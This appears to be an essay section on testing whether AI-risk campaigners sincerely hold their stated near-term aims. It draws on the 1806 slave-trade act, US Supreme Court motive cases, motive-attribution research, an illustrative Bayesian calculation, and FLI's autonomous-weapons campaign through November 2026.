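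The three philosophers would judge those abolitionists differently. Schwartzman's definition of sincerity is the easiest for them to meet. If they believed the measure would hurt France or help British planters, they could say so sincerely, like the judge who based his opinion on one of two good reasons. Audi's test is harder to meet. Some of them might have voted for the bill purely as a war measure, but it is hard to believe that people who had spent years trying to end the trade would have organised around a commercial restriction for its own sake.

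Wilberforce's side fares worst by Rawls's standard, because it argued from its opponents' premises without explaining its intentions. Rawls praises other campaigners, the Abolitionists and the civil rights movement, who were open about the religious roots of their views. He thinks they met his requirements because those views also supported basic constitutional values. Wilberforce's side kept quiet about its moral reasons and relied on practical ones. If its indifference was an act, it also fails Newey's test, since it invited other members to believe that the bill had little to do with abolition.

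The deception had limits. After so many failed bills, everyone in Parliament must have known what Wilberforce ultimately wanted. Thomas Clarkson was also touring the country to rally support for new petitions, and the bill became a focus for them. But members could miss the connection between this particular bill and the larger aim. Existential-risk advocates are in a similar position today. Their fear of extinction is well known, so they could only hide how a given near-term law might help prevent it.

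The connection mattered because the bill would have a far larger effect than it appeared to. According to Discovering Bristol, few members who supported the slave trade seemed to realise that the bill would destroy between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British trade. They could have worked this out from the bill's terms and the shipping figures, without knowing anyone's motives. But knowing how much the abolitionists wanted the bill would have given them a reason to check.

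The tactic is easy to forgive because the cause was so plainly just. Someone who approves of it in 1806 should be ready to approve of it, or at least excuse it, when campaigners for a cause he detests use it. The Act does show that a law can be a great improvement even when people conceal their purpose in backing it.

On 10 June 1806, 18 days after the date on the Act, the Secretary of State, Charles James Fox, made the next demand in a motion to the Commons. According to an abridged report of the debate, reprinted in African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011), Fox told the House that his motion would tend towards "the total abolition of the African Slave Trade", and that if he had achieved nothing else in between 30 and 40 years as a member he would think his life well spent. A member who had backed the Act to injure France, and who wanted to keep the rest of the trade,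 would have had good reason to ask in May what its supporters planned for June, but the answer would not have made the Act any less right.

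## How sincerity could be tested fairly

Nobody can observe a motive directly, so American courts infer motives from conduct, documents and timing. Four Supreme Court cases are especially useful for judging campaigners. Two concern men who refused military service, and the other two concern public bodies accused of hiding the real reason for a decision.

### Conscientious objectors

American draft law in the 1950s excused men who opposed war in any form because of their religious training and belief. Each man had to convince the draft authorities that his objection was sincere. In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court called sincerity "purely a subjective question" and held that outward facts mattered only if they helped answer it.

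Witmer was a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a hat factory and farmed part of his father's land. In January 1951 he asked for exemption both as a farmer, promising to contribute to the war effort, and as a conscientious objector. On the same forms he wrote that the exemption for ministers did not apply to him, but after his draft board refused both requests, he said he was a minister. He later told a Justice Department hearing that a child who makes snowballs is as much to blame as the one who throws them, which is hard to reconcile with his offer to farm for the war. He produced no evidence that he had spoken against war before he needed the exemption.

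The Court upheld his conviction for refusing to serve, but it decided only that the draft authorities had some factual basis for doubting him, not that he was lying. Their file was mixed. The FBI's report included statements that he seemed "very religious and very sincere", and the hearing officer recommended the exemption. His contradictory remarks about the war effort are real evidence against him. His late claim to be a minister is weaker evidence because Jehovah's Witnesses regard every member as a minister, as the Court acknowledged in a footnote.

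Ten years later, in *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the cases of three men with unorthodox religious beliefs. It held that a draft board may not reject a belief because it seems false or incomprehensible, but may ask whether the man truly holds it, which is a question of fact. Seeger had studied Quaker teaching closely and devoted his spare time to a Quaker service organisation. He had also claimed the exemption only after his student deferment had been renewed several times. A suspicious official might have found that timing convenient, but the Court of Appeals saw no reason to question his sincerity.

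Another of the three, Jakobson, lost before an appeal board that didn't explain its decision. The board might have thought him insincere, or it might have thought his beliefs were only a personal moral code, which the law did not protect. The Court of Appeals ordered the charge dismissed because it could not tell which, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Critics of existential-risk advocates should likewise separate whether a belief is sincere from whether it is plausible. Many researchers say they fear that AI could kill everyone, so even if a critic finds the idea absurd, that is poor evidence that a particular campaigner is pretending.

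A critic can't establish what a campaigner wants by explaining what her movement's philosophy implies. In the boxer Muhammad Ali's draft case, *Clay v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court said that the authorities must consider the man as an individual, and not their own interpretation of his sect's dogma. If a child-safety campaigner works at a charity that effective altruists fund, that may justify asking about her motives, but it doesn't show what they are.

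### Officials with unstated reasons

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977) concerned a suburb of Chicago with 64,000 residents, only 27 of them black. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 townhouses there for people on low and moderate incomes. The village refused to rezone the land, and the developer and several individuals sued, alleging racial discrimination. The Court observed that public bodies rarely act for a single reason, so the plaintiffs had to prove only that discrimination was one motivating factor. It then suggested where a judge might look for proof:

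- the effect of the decision, if it falls more heavily on one group
- the history behind the decision
- the events that led up to it
- departures from the usual procedure
- departures from the considerations that the body normally treats as important
- statements that members made at the time, including those in minutes and reports

The refusal arguably fell more heavily on racial minorities, who made up 18 per cent of the area's population but 40 per cent of the income groups eligible for the homes. Most of the other evidence favoured the village. It had zoned the surrounding land for single-family houses since 1959, long before anyone proposed the townhouses. It followed its usual procedure, held extra hearings and applied an existing policy on where apartments could go. The Court found it curious that nobody had asked the village's planner for an opinion, but the plaintiffs had not shown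 what part he usually played, and they lost on the constitutional claim.

The Court said it would have been a far different case if the village had suddenly changed the zoning after learning of the plans. So an investigator has to know how an organisation normally behaves before she can call its behaviour suspicious. If an AI group starts a campaign on children's chatbots a week after a poll shows that parents are worried, the timing looks opportunistic, but it is normal for the group if it times all its campaigns by the polls.

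The Court added in a footnote that, even if a discriminatory motive had been proved, the village would have had the chance to show that it would have made the same decision without that motive. Audi's test for citizens is much the same, but the Court also required the accuser to produce evidence of the improper motive before the accused had to answer.

The U.S. Supreme Court found that the government had given a contrived reason for a decision in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department wanted the answers to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The parties later agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no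 sign that he was thinking of the Act. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General, and their letter requesting the question drew heavily on contributions from Ross's department. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to provide the data, the Justice Department declined.

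The Court accepted that officials often have unstated reasons, including political ones, and that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because others exist. It objected that Ross's sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived". It sent the matter back for a better explanation but did not hold the decision itself invalid, and it found the question a reasonable choice on the evidence. A group that backs a deepfake law partly because it wants a regulator is like an ordinary official with several reasons, while a group that decided on the regulator first and then searched for a harm to justify it is like Ross.

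SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) records a 5–4 vote. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting on this point, argued that the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. He thought the Justice Department might have avoided the meeting because the Bureau's staff wanted to talk it out of its request. He also warned that a distrustful judge could arrange the facts to look like a conspiracy. As an example, he cited similar evidence that Republican Senate staff had collected against an internet regulation adopted under President Obama.

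Thomas's corkboard fairly describes how critics treated Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, where their evidence was a scholarship and the times of some reposts. It is less fair to the case against Ross, whose staff left a record of their search for a reason. But few people who accuse a campaign group of insincerity will see 12,000 pages of its internal papers. They usually have to rely on weaker evidence, which leaves more room for their own sympathies to influence how they read it.

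### Why opponents misjudge each other

*Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of how people explain the behaviour of their own side and of their opponents. In the first, the researchers randomly assigned 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate how far certain feelings motivated either their own party or the opposing one in political conflict. Half the feelings were forms of love for the party's own members, such as compassion, and half were forms of hate for the other party. In two more studies, Israelis and Palestinians judged whether love of their own side or hatred of the other explained support for violence across the Gaza border. The table gives the average ratings.

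| Who gave the ratings | Scale | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Americans | 1–7 | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 1–4 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 1–4 | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Each group thought its own side was motivated more by love than by hate, and its opponents more by hate than by love. The gap was tiny when Palestinians rated themselves and large almost everywhere else. Only 19 per cent of the American sample leaned Republican, but the study's *Supporting Information* reports that party made no difference to the pattern. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias for groups in conflict* (2025) found the same pattern between American parties, with an effect about as large as in the original study.

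In the fourth study, 498 Israelis rated Palestinian motives and then answered questions about peace. Those who saw more hate than love were less willing to negotiate, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

The fifth study tried to correct the tendency. It asked 331 Americans to rate both parties' motives, and offered some of them money for judging the other party accurately. People without the offer rated their opponents at 5.27 for hate and 3.89 for love, while those with it rated them at 4.35 for hate and 4.70 for love. The result seems encouraging but is inconclusive, because a party's true motives can't be checked and some people may have guessed that the researchers wanted charitable ratings. Payment has had smaller effects where the answers can be checked. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found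 that it reduced partisan bias in judging headlines by about 30 per cent. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports an experiment in which the reduction was 21.6 per cent, even though people could gain or lose $1.50 on each judgement.

Waytz and colleagues measured love and hate rather than sincerity and deceit. They also use "bias" to mean a tendency, not necessarily a mistake, since one side in a conflict may really be more hateful. Still, if two groups each think the other is the hateful one, they can't both be right. Something similar probably happens in arguments about AI, where critics think advocates want power and advocates think critics want to protect companies. Writing for one's own side may make these judgments worse. Rathje and colleagues found that people judged news less accurately when paid to identify stories their political allies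 would like, and much of the commentary on existential-risk advocates has an audience of the writer's allies.

### Six questions

The court cases and the psychology suggest a test that an investigator can apply to any group, whether or not she likes it:

1. Does the group disclose its other motive to the people it is trying to persuade?
2. Do its private statements agree with its public ones?
3. Does it bear costs for the near-term cause?
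4. Does it keep working on the cause when the strategic benefit fades?
5. What does it do in divergence cases, in which the near-term cause and the existential-risk goal call for different actions?
6. Do its proposals fit the harm it describes?

The group that lobbies for a deepfake law also wants the law's new regulator to supervise advanced AI one day. It has been open with a legislator if it tells her both things, but not if it mentions its hopes for the regulator only to its donors. An insincere group can fake disclosure by putting it on a page its audience never visits or by using vague words. "Long-term safety", for example, may mean human survival to the group's founders and a child's later mental health to a parent. The investigator can check by asking a few people who attended the group's meetings what they think the group wants.

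Private papers exposed Ross, and they could expose a campaign group too, but a difference in emphasis isn't enough to show insincerity. The founders may talk mostly about extinction to donors and mostly about fake images to victims, as long as neither audience would feel misled on hearing the other speech. A disciplined group can pass this part of the test by writing nothing down, so a clean set of documents proves little. Leaks can also make a sincere group look insincere, because whoever leaks a memo chooses which pages to release. A line calling deepfakes "a useful issue" would mean something different if the group had written on the next page that it would work on them anyway.

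A sacrifice is evidence only of the belief it was made for. Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity when he left OpenAI, which is good evidence that he fears advanced AI but no evidence about his views on deepfakes. A rich donor can also fake commitment by funding a large campaign. If the campaign's founders care only about extinction, heavy spending on near-term harms may even suggest an ulterior purpose. The strongest evidence is a sacrifice that damages the supposed hidden goal, such as a public quarrel over deepfakes with a senator whose vote the group needs on advanced AI.

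The investigator can test persistence by watching whether the group keeps lobbying if legislators drop the regulator from the bill. She can also check the group's past work, as the Court did when it noticed that Witmer had no record of opposing war. A group that worked on faked images before anyone connected them with a regulator has a strong answer to its critics. An insincere group could keep up appearances by signing a letter every year and leaving its web page up. Sincere groups also stop campaigning, because a law passes or a grant runs out, so she should compare how the group ended its other campaigns.

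Divergence cases, where helping present victims conflicts with reducing extinction risk, are the hardest to fake. Imagine that a congressional leader offers the group a strong deepfake law on condition that the states lose their power to regulate advanced AI. A group that was only pretending to care about deepfake victims would have little reason to accept, because it would be giving up what its critics say is all it cares about. Refusal is weaker evidence. It shows that the group puts extinction first, which it may have said openly for years, and it suggests insincerity mainly if the group had told victims that their interests came first. Someone who cares about victims might reasonably refuse to trade away every state law on advanced AI, but someone who would not trade away one minor reporting rule doesn't care about them much. An insincere group could still stage a sacrifice, for example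 by dropping a demand that was going to fail anyway, so investigators should find out what the group thought it was giving up.

The last question is whether the measures would help with the problem. A duty to label synthetic images addresses deepfakes, while a duty to report how much computing power a company used to train a model does not, though it could fit a bill that also names risks from advanced AI. An investigator should therefore compare the measures with every harm the bill names, including any the investigator finds far-fetched. A drafter can make the visible parts fit and hide a wider power in a definition, such as one that lets the regulator add "any system it considers dangerous". A poor fit can also be innocent, since bills pick up unrelated clauses when legislators bargain.

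These questions test for different kinds of insincerity. A group's disclosures and private statements show whether it hides a motive, while its sacrifices, its persistence and its choices when the two causes diverge show whether it cares about the near-term cause at all. A group can do well on one set and badly on the other, and a single score would hide that difference.

### An illustrative calculation

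There will usually be evidence on both sides, and a simple calculation can combine it. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A journalist wants to know whether the deepfake group conceals its extinction motive or is open about it, and at first she thinks the two equally likely. She then finds that the group spends little on deepfakes and has published a statement naming extinction as its main concern. She estimates how often she would see each finding with a group that conceals its motive, and how often with one that is open about it.

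| Finding | Probability if the motive is concealed | Probability if the motive is open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low spending on the cause | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Published disclosure of the extinction motive | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A concealing group has some chance of disclosing, because it might publish a statement where legislators and parents are unlikely to see it. If the two findings are independent within each kind of group, she can multiply her starting odds by both ratios. Starting from even odds, which are 1, she gets 1 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. She then divides the odds by the odds plus one to get the probability, and 0.3 ÷ 1.3 is about 23 per cent.

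Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 groups that conceal the motive, 60 spend little, and 6 of those also publish a disclosure. Out of 100 open groups, 40 spend little, and 20 of those also publish one. The journalist's group is one of the 26 that spend little and publish a disclosure, and 6 of those 26 conceal the motive.

Her answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below makes one change and keeps the rest as before.

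| Change | Final odds of concealment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.3 | 23% |
| She starts at 3 to 1 for concealment | 0.9 | 47% |
| She starts at 9 to 1 for concealment | 2.7 | 73% |
| The group spends heavily (0.4 if concealed, 0.6 if open) | 0.13 | 12% |
| The disclosure is on an obscure page (0.4 if concealed, 0.5 if open) | 1.2 | 55% |
| The group has published no disclosure (0.9 if concealed, 0.5 if open) | 2.7 | 73% |
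| The findings are not independent (9 concealing groups in 100 show both, and 12 open ones) | 0.75 | 43% |

Her findings about disclosure matter much more than her findings about spending. Moving the statement to an obscure page is enough to make concealment more likely than not. The test therefore includes whether the audience itself received the disclosure.

Starting beliefs matter almost as much. A hostile critic who begins 90 per cent sure of concealment ends at 73 per cent, and a friend of the group who begins at 10 per cent ends at about 3. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence and become less suspicious, yet they still disagree, and neither needs to assume that the other is arguing in bad faith.

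The last row keeps the original figures for each finding but allows the two to be connected. Small open groups may have neither the money for campaigns nor the staff to write about their motives, so fewer of them would show both findings. Concealing groups that run large campaigns may avoid disclosure because they have more to lose. Such connections can badly distort a longer investigation. If a critic finds six suspicious signs, each with a ratio of 1.5, and multiplies the ratios, even odds become about 11 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. If all six signs have the same cause, such as a shortage of money, they amount to roughly one sign, and the probability is only 60 per cent.

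The tendency that Waytz and colleagues found could affect the ratios too. Someone who dislikes the group will easily imagine concealing groups spending little, and will forget how many honest ones do the same. It would help to write the ratios down before looking at the evidence, or to get estimates from someone who doesn't know which group is being investigated. The journalist could also do the same calculation for an environmental charity that campaigns against air pollution partly because of climate change. If the charity looks as insincere as the AI group, she has probably found something common to most lobbying.

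### The same questions for accusers

People who make the insincerity charge are usually campaigning for something as well. Suppose a trade association of AI companies says that existential-risk advocates are using children to win power over the industry. The association should disclose who pays for its work, including to the parents it addresses. Its private advice to members should match its public statements about child safety. If it claims to care more sincerely about children than its opponents do, an investigator can ask what it has spent on them, whether it worked on child safety before the advocates did, and what it did when a rule that protected children would have cost its members money.

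Academic critics should face the same test, and some would easily pass on persistence. Timnit Gebru worked on bias in AI before she attacked effective altruism, so it is implausible that she took up present harms to discredit people who fear extinction. She and her allies might still gain funding or influence if the public accepted their view, but existential-risk groups might gain from theirs too, and a possible gain can't be treated as proof of a hidden motive in only one of the two groups.

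The motive behind an accusation has the same limited relevance as the motive behind a law. Opponents of the census question had political interests of their own. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports that experts expected an undercount of about 6.5 million people, which could have reduced Democratic representation. Those interests were a reason to check the opponents' claims carefully, but they didn't change the fact that Ross's policy director had gone looking for a rationale. Likewise, a trade association with an obvious interest may find a real document that shows an advocate misleading parents, and the advocate can't answer it by pointing to who found it.

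The remedy an accuser proposes should also fit the complaint. If the backers of a law on children's chatbots hid a motive, legislators can make them disclose it and can limit the regulator to the powers needed to address the stated harms. A hidden motive is not a reason to leave children unprotected, and an accuser who asks for that should explain his own motives.

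## Autonomous weapons, the oldest test case

Existential-risk advocates were campaigning against autonomous weapons by 2015, years before chatbots or deepfakes became political issues. They produced open letters, a film, a handbook for diplomats and a frank explanation of their motives, written for people who shared their fear of extinction. In that explanation, FLI called governing these weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing AGI. Critics could cite this as strong evidence for their charge, so the context of the quotation matters.

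### Who started the campaign

Humanitarian groups started the campaign against autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes Human Rights Watch, launched in London in April 2013, according to PTV News' *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots*. The same month, Christof Heyns, the United Nations (UN) investigator of unlawful killings, recommended national moratoriums on the weapons. That November, governments agreed to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and their experts first met in May 2014. *A Diplomat’s Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gives these dates without crediting the institute, which was founded only in 2014.

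Human Rights Watch also recruited Stuart Russell, the scientist who did most to connect the two groups. He later became one of the best-known academics to warn that people could lose control of advanced AI. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalls that the organisation emailed him in February 2013 to ask for his support. He belonged to its Northern California committee and had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, but he was puzzled by the email, which raised the possibility of robots shooting children who were playing with toy guns. He suggested that computer scientists begin with a professional rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

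By the time he addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva in 2015, Russell had come to think that the emphasis on accidental shootings was a mistake, because a weapon that needs no supervision would change who could kill and how many people they could kill. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million such quadcopters. He doubted that morality alone would sway the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. He believed that argument, and he has described his choice of it in print.

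### FLI's part

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) helped to organise an open letter calling for a ban. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) announced it with signatures from more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people. Russell puts the eventual totals at 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. FLI's announcement of a second letter, from robotics companies in 2017, quotes a claim that the first had helped to "begin formal talks" at the UN. That claim is generous, since governments had already been meeting for more than a year before the first letter, although they did not set up a formal group of experts until 2016. The same announcement acknowledges that humanitarian organisations had already called for a ban.

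Russell then decided the public needed to see the weapon. Journalists kept illustrating the subject with pictures from the *Terminator* films, which made people think the problem was a conscious machine that hated humans. He used FLI's money and worked with a digital effects company to make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which an arms manufacturer shows off a tiny killer quadcopter and unknown attackers use swarms of them against members of Congress and students. It premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017 and soon had millions of views. The Russian ambassador complained that such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Russell was pleased that stills from the film gradually replaced the Terminator pictures in news reports, though the Terminator pictures would have been more useful to him if he had wanted the weapons campaign to spread fear of an AI takeover.

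FLI's next project, in July 2018, was a pledge not to take part in making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and groups and 2,400 individuals backed it, according to Common Dreams (2018). Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI co-founder, told reporters he wanted to avoid an arms race and a future "with robots flying around killing everybody". Max Tegmark said the weapons were as "disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *AI leaders Musk, Tegmark, and DeepMind call for autonomous weapons systems ban* (2018). Neither man mentioned AGI in those remarks.

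### Aguirre's case to fellow advocates

In November 2020, Aguirre published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a website where many existential-risk advocates discuss AI. He published it there because FLI had the "strong impression" that parts of the effective altruism movement thought the issue unimportant.

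He put the AGI argument first and said it was particularly important to FLI and to his readers. He argued that autonomous weapons and AGI present similar problems. In both cases, states may race each other, keep their work secret and lose control of systems they cannot predict. Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. Institutions that could manage such a race would have to be built. Bodies that already set principles for AI, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they avoid the questions of national power that would dominate a dangerous race to AGI. A treaty on weapons would give military powers practice at answering those questions. It also looked achievable, because most AI researchers opposed the weapons and few companies yet made money from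 the kinds a treaty might ban.

One reader pointed out that countries can know they would all be better off cooperating and still race, because each fears that the others will cheat. Merely learning the benefits of cooperation from a precedent would not remove that fear. Aguirre agreed and said he had written unclearly. His argument holds only if the treaty produces working inspection and enforcement methods that governments could adapt to AGI. But the example he preferred, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no clear enforcement mechanism, as FLI concedes in its position paper.

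His other two arguments would hold even if AGI were impossible. Small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill many people without commanding an army. Autonomous weapons of all kinds could start or escalate wars, including nuclear ones. Aguirre added a moral objection, calling it "a deep moral error" to delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. He admitted that this was not the foremost concern for someone adding up expected benefits and harms.

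### The arithmetic

By Aguirre's estimates, mass killing with drones would cost about as much per death as with a nuclear warhead, and the drones would cost far less to develop. He assumes that a drone costs $100 to make in bulk and that half of the drones kill someone, which comes to $200 per death. He doubles that to cover delivery, giving $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. A nuclear warhead that killed an estimated 200,000 people in San Francisco would match $400 per death if it cost $80 million. Aguirre puts the price of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development.

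Only the top row of this table is his. The others show what happens if the drones cost more or kill less often.

| Price per drone | Share that kill someone | Cost per death, with delivery | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $400 | $40 million |
| $100 | 5% | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $1,000 | 50% | $4,000 | $400 million |
| $1,000 | 5% | $40,000 | $4 billion |

A large state could afford any of these, so governments would remain a danger even under quite pessimistic assumptions about the drones. The danger from terrorists depends much more on the low price. The calculation also assumes that the last of 200,000 drones is as likely to kill as the first, although by then people would have taken cover.

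Kyle Bogosian, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who had already written two long posts on the subject, pressed this point in the comments. He said that drones costing about $100 had a range of only about 100 metres, that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any moment, and that the batteries would run out within minutes. He added that nobody seemed to be developing such drones three years after *Slaughterbots*. Aguirre replied that Bogosian had assumed little progress in attack and a great deal in defence, and pointed to the Turkish Kargu drone. According to Russell, the Kargu-2 is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive, and a UN report described its use against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. This is good evidence that armies want autonomous drones, but not evidence about whether anyone can make one for $100.

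Aguirre's estimate for nuclear war involves much larger numbers. He assumes that such a war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year, and cites estimates of about 0.5 to 20 per cent for its probability over the next few decades. He then supposes that autonomous weapons raise that probability by a tenth, so that a 5 per cent chance would become 5.5 per cent. The lowest figures give 1 billion × 0.005 × 0.1, or 500,000 expected deaths, and the highest give 7 billion × 0.2 × 0.1, or 140 million, though Aguirre gives 150 million.

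He weighs this against the lives of soldiers who would survive because machines fought in their place. Suppose autonomous weapons save N soldiers but raise the probability of a nuclear war from p to q, and that such a war would kill M people. The weapons are then expected to kill more people than they save if (q − p) × M is greater than N. If N is 50,000 and M is 4 billion, this happens when the probability rises by more than one in 80,000.

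Bogosian estimated a larger saving in lives. He said conflicts involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so automation would save some 650,000 lives over three decades if it prevented a quarter of those deaths. The table compares that saving with the nuclear risk. The middle row uses averages that he suggested.

| Deaths in a nuclear war | Probability over the next few decades | Expected deaths from a 10% rise in that probability | Rise that would cancel 650,000 lives saved |
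|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 500,000 | 13% |
| 4 billion | 10% | 40 million | 0.16% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 140 million | 0.05% |

Except in the most optimistic case, a very small increase in the risk of nuclear war outweighs everything else. Bogosian accepted that a 10 per cent rise would be enough, but he thought that figure too pessimistic and mainly disputed that the risk would rise at all. He argued that if the first clash between two armies destroys only machines, their governments have less reason to retaliate. If he is right, and autonomous weapons make nuclear war a tenth less likely, the same multiplication gives between 500,000 and 140 million lives saved.

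So the result rests on the assumption that the weapons make nuclear war more likely. Aguirre argues that because an army wants its machines to be predictable to itself but not to its enemy, rival systems would react to each other in ways nobody foresaw and too quickly for anyone to intervene. FLI's guide for diplomats adds that in wargames run by RAND, an American research institute, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This supports the claim that the risk would rise, but not by how much, and Aguirre offers no source for the 10 per cent.

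Aguirre's calculation also estimates the harm from the weapons without estimating how much of it a campaign could prevent. In the middle row, a treaty that removed a hundredth of the added risk would prevent 400,000 expected deaths, which seems an excellent use of a small charity's time. But Aguirre wanted governments to start by banning small drones that hunt people, which he thought would be the easiest treaty to get. He expected larger systems built to fight each other to escalate a war, so a ban on the small drones would do less to reduce the danger that dominates his figures.

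### Resistance from their own side

In earlier posts, Bogosian had concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that autonomous weapons were more likely to be good than bad and that efforts to oppose them were not justified. He rejected the common complaint that nobody could be held responsible for a machine's mistakes, since a court or an army could still punish the commander who sent it, the staff who maintained it or the company that built it. He also doubted that safer wars would become so much more frequent that total deaths would rise. If half of those killed in war are civilians, removing every soldier from the battlefield halves the deaths in each war, and the number of wars would have to more than double for total deaths to rise. If three-quarters are civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough, but he thought even that unlikely.

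This assumes that each war would kill as many civilians as before. Russell answers such arguments by saying that autonomous weapons may not be used as drones are now, and that different people with different aims could use them to kill far more civilians. Bogosian worried that rulers might turn obedient machines on their own citizens, and thought campaigners should concentrate on that. He also shared FLI's larger fear of badly controlled AGI and accepted that an arms race would probably raise that risk, but he still thought FLI's campaign was a mistake.

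On LessWrong the objections were more about strategy. One reader expected a treaty to improve neither the military use of AI nor the development of AGI, and to use up goodwill that governments and companies might have had for more important rules. He thought there was a good chance that the first powerful AGI would come from scientific or commercial work, which a treaty about warfare would hardly affect. He also thought little of rules requiring human control, because an army could satisfy them by having someone in an office press "confirm" every time. Aguirre replied that international agreements tend to make further agreements easier, but said he could be wrong. He said a sensible treaty on powerful AI was clearly more important than one on weapons, but he doubted that anyone would have to choose between them.

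Another reader distrusted most regulation and disliked FLI's use of viral videos and strong rhetoric in place of careful analysis. He feared people who argued badly about weapons would lose the trust they needed to pass laws on the safety of advanced AI. Aguirre answered that arms-control treaties were a better comparison than domestic regulation, and that the ban on biological weapons had made the world safer without harming the biotechnology industry. He did not really address the complaint about rhetoric. Someone else thought a treaty would only delay the weapons, since universities and delivery companies were developing much the same navigation software. Aguirre agreed that determined people would eventually get them, but saw a great difference between amateurs' drones and an open arms race among major powers.

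The quarrel is strong evidence against a shared plan to use autonomous weapons as a front for AGI policy. If the movement had had such a plan, FLI would not have needed to explain to the movement's members, five years after the open letter, how the two issues were connected. The quarrel is weaker evidence about FLI's own motives, because anyone trying to persuade people who rank extinction first will naturally talk about AGI. But Aguirre also said that the AGI argument mattered especially to FLI, and there is no reason to disbelieve him. FLI appears to have had mixed motives, and the hope of setting a precedent was a large part of them.

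Those motives also overlapped more than they would in a campaign about deepfakes. If Aguirre is right about mass killing and nuclear escalation, someone who cares only about global catastrophes has reason to oppose autonomous weapons whatever happens with AGI. Autonomous weapons are therefore a fairly easy test for existential-risk advocates to pass, and a good record on them should reassure parents only a little about the sincerity of a campaign on children's chatbots.

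### The treaty talks up to November 2026

FLI does not yet have its treaty. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a proposal. After a round of talks failed in 2021, supporters of a ban turned to the UN General Assembly. In 2023 it passed the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five. According to Stop Killer Robots, 96 states attended consultations in New York in May 2025.

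In early September 2026, the expert group in the CCW talks agreed on a text by consensus, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The draft is meant to keep "appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons, but it does not ban those that target people. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticises that omission. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted the CCW's review conference in November to allow one year for negotiating a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

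They did not get it. The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia had opposed binding rules and that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts are to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

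### FLI's record against the six questions

FLI had also stated the AGI motive on its public website, five months before Aguirre's post on a forum for insiders. In *FLI’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) called the weapons an early test for avoiding an AI arms race. Jones argued that if states could not prevent such a race in weapons, it was nearly impossible to see how they would avoid a reckless one towards AGI. The paper gave two other reasons as well, the moral objection and the danger of mass killing.

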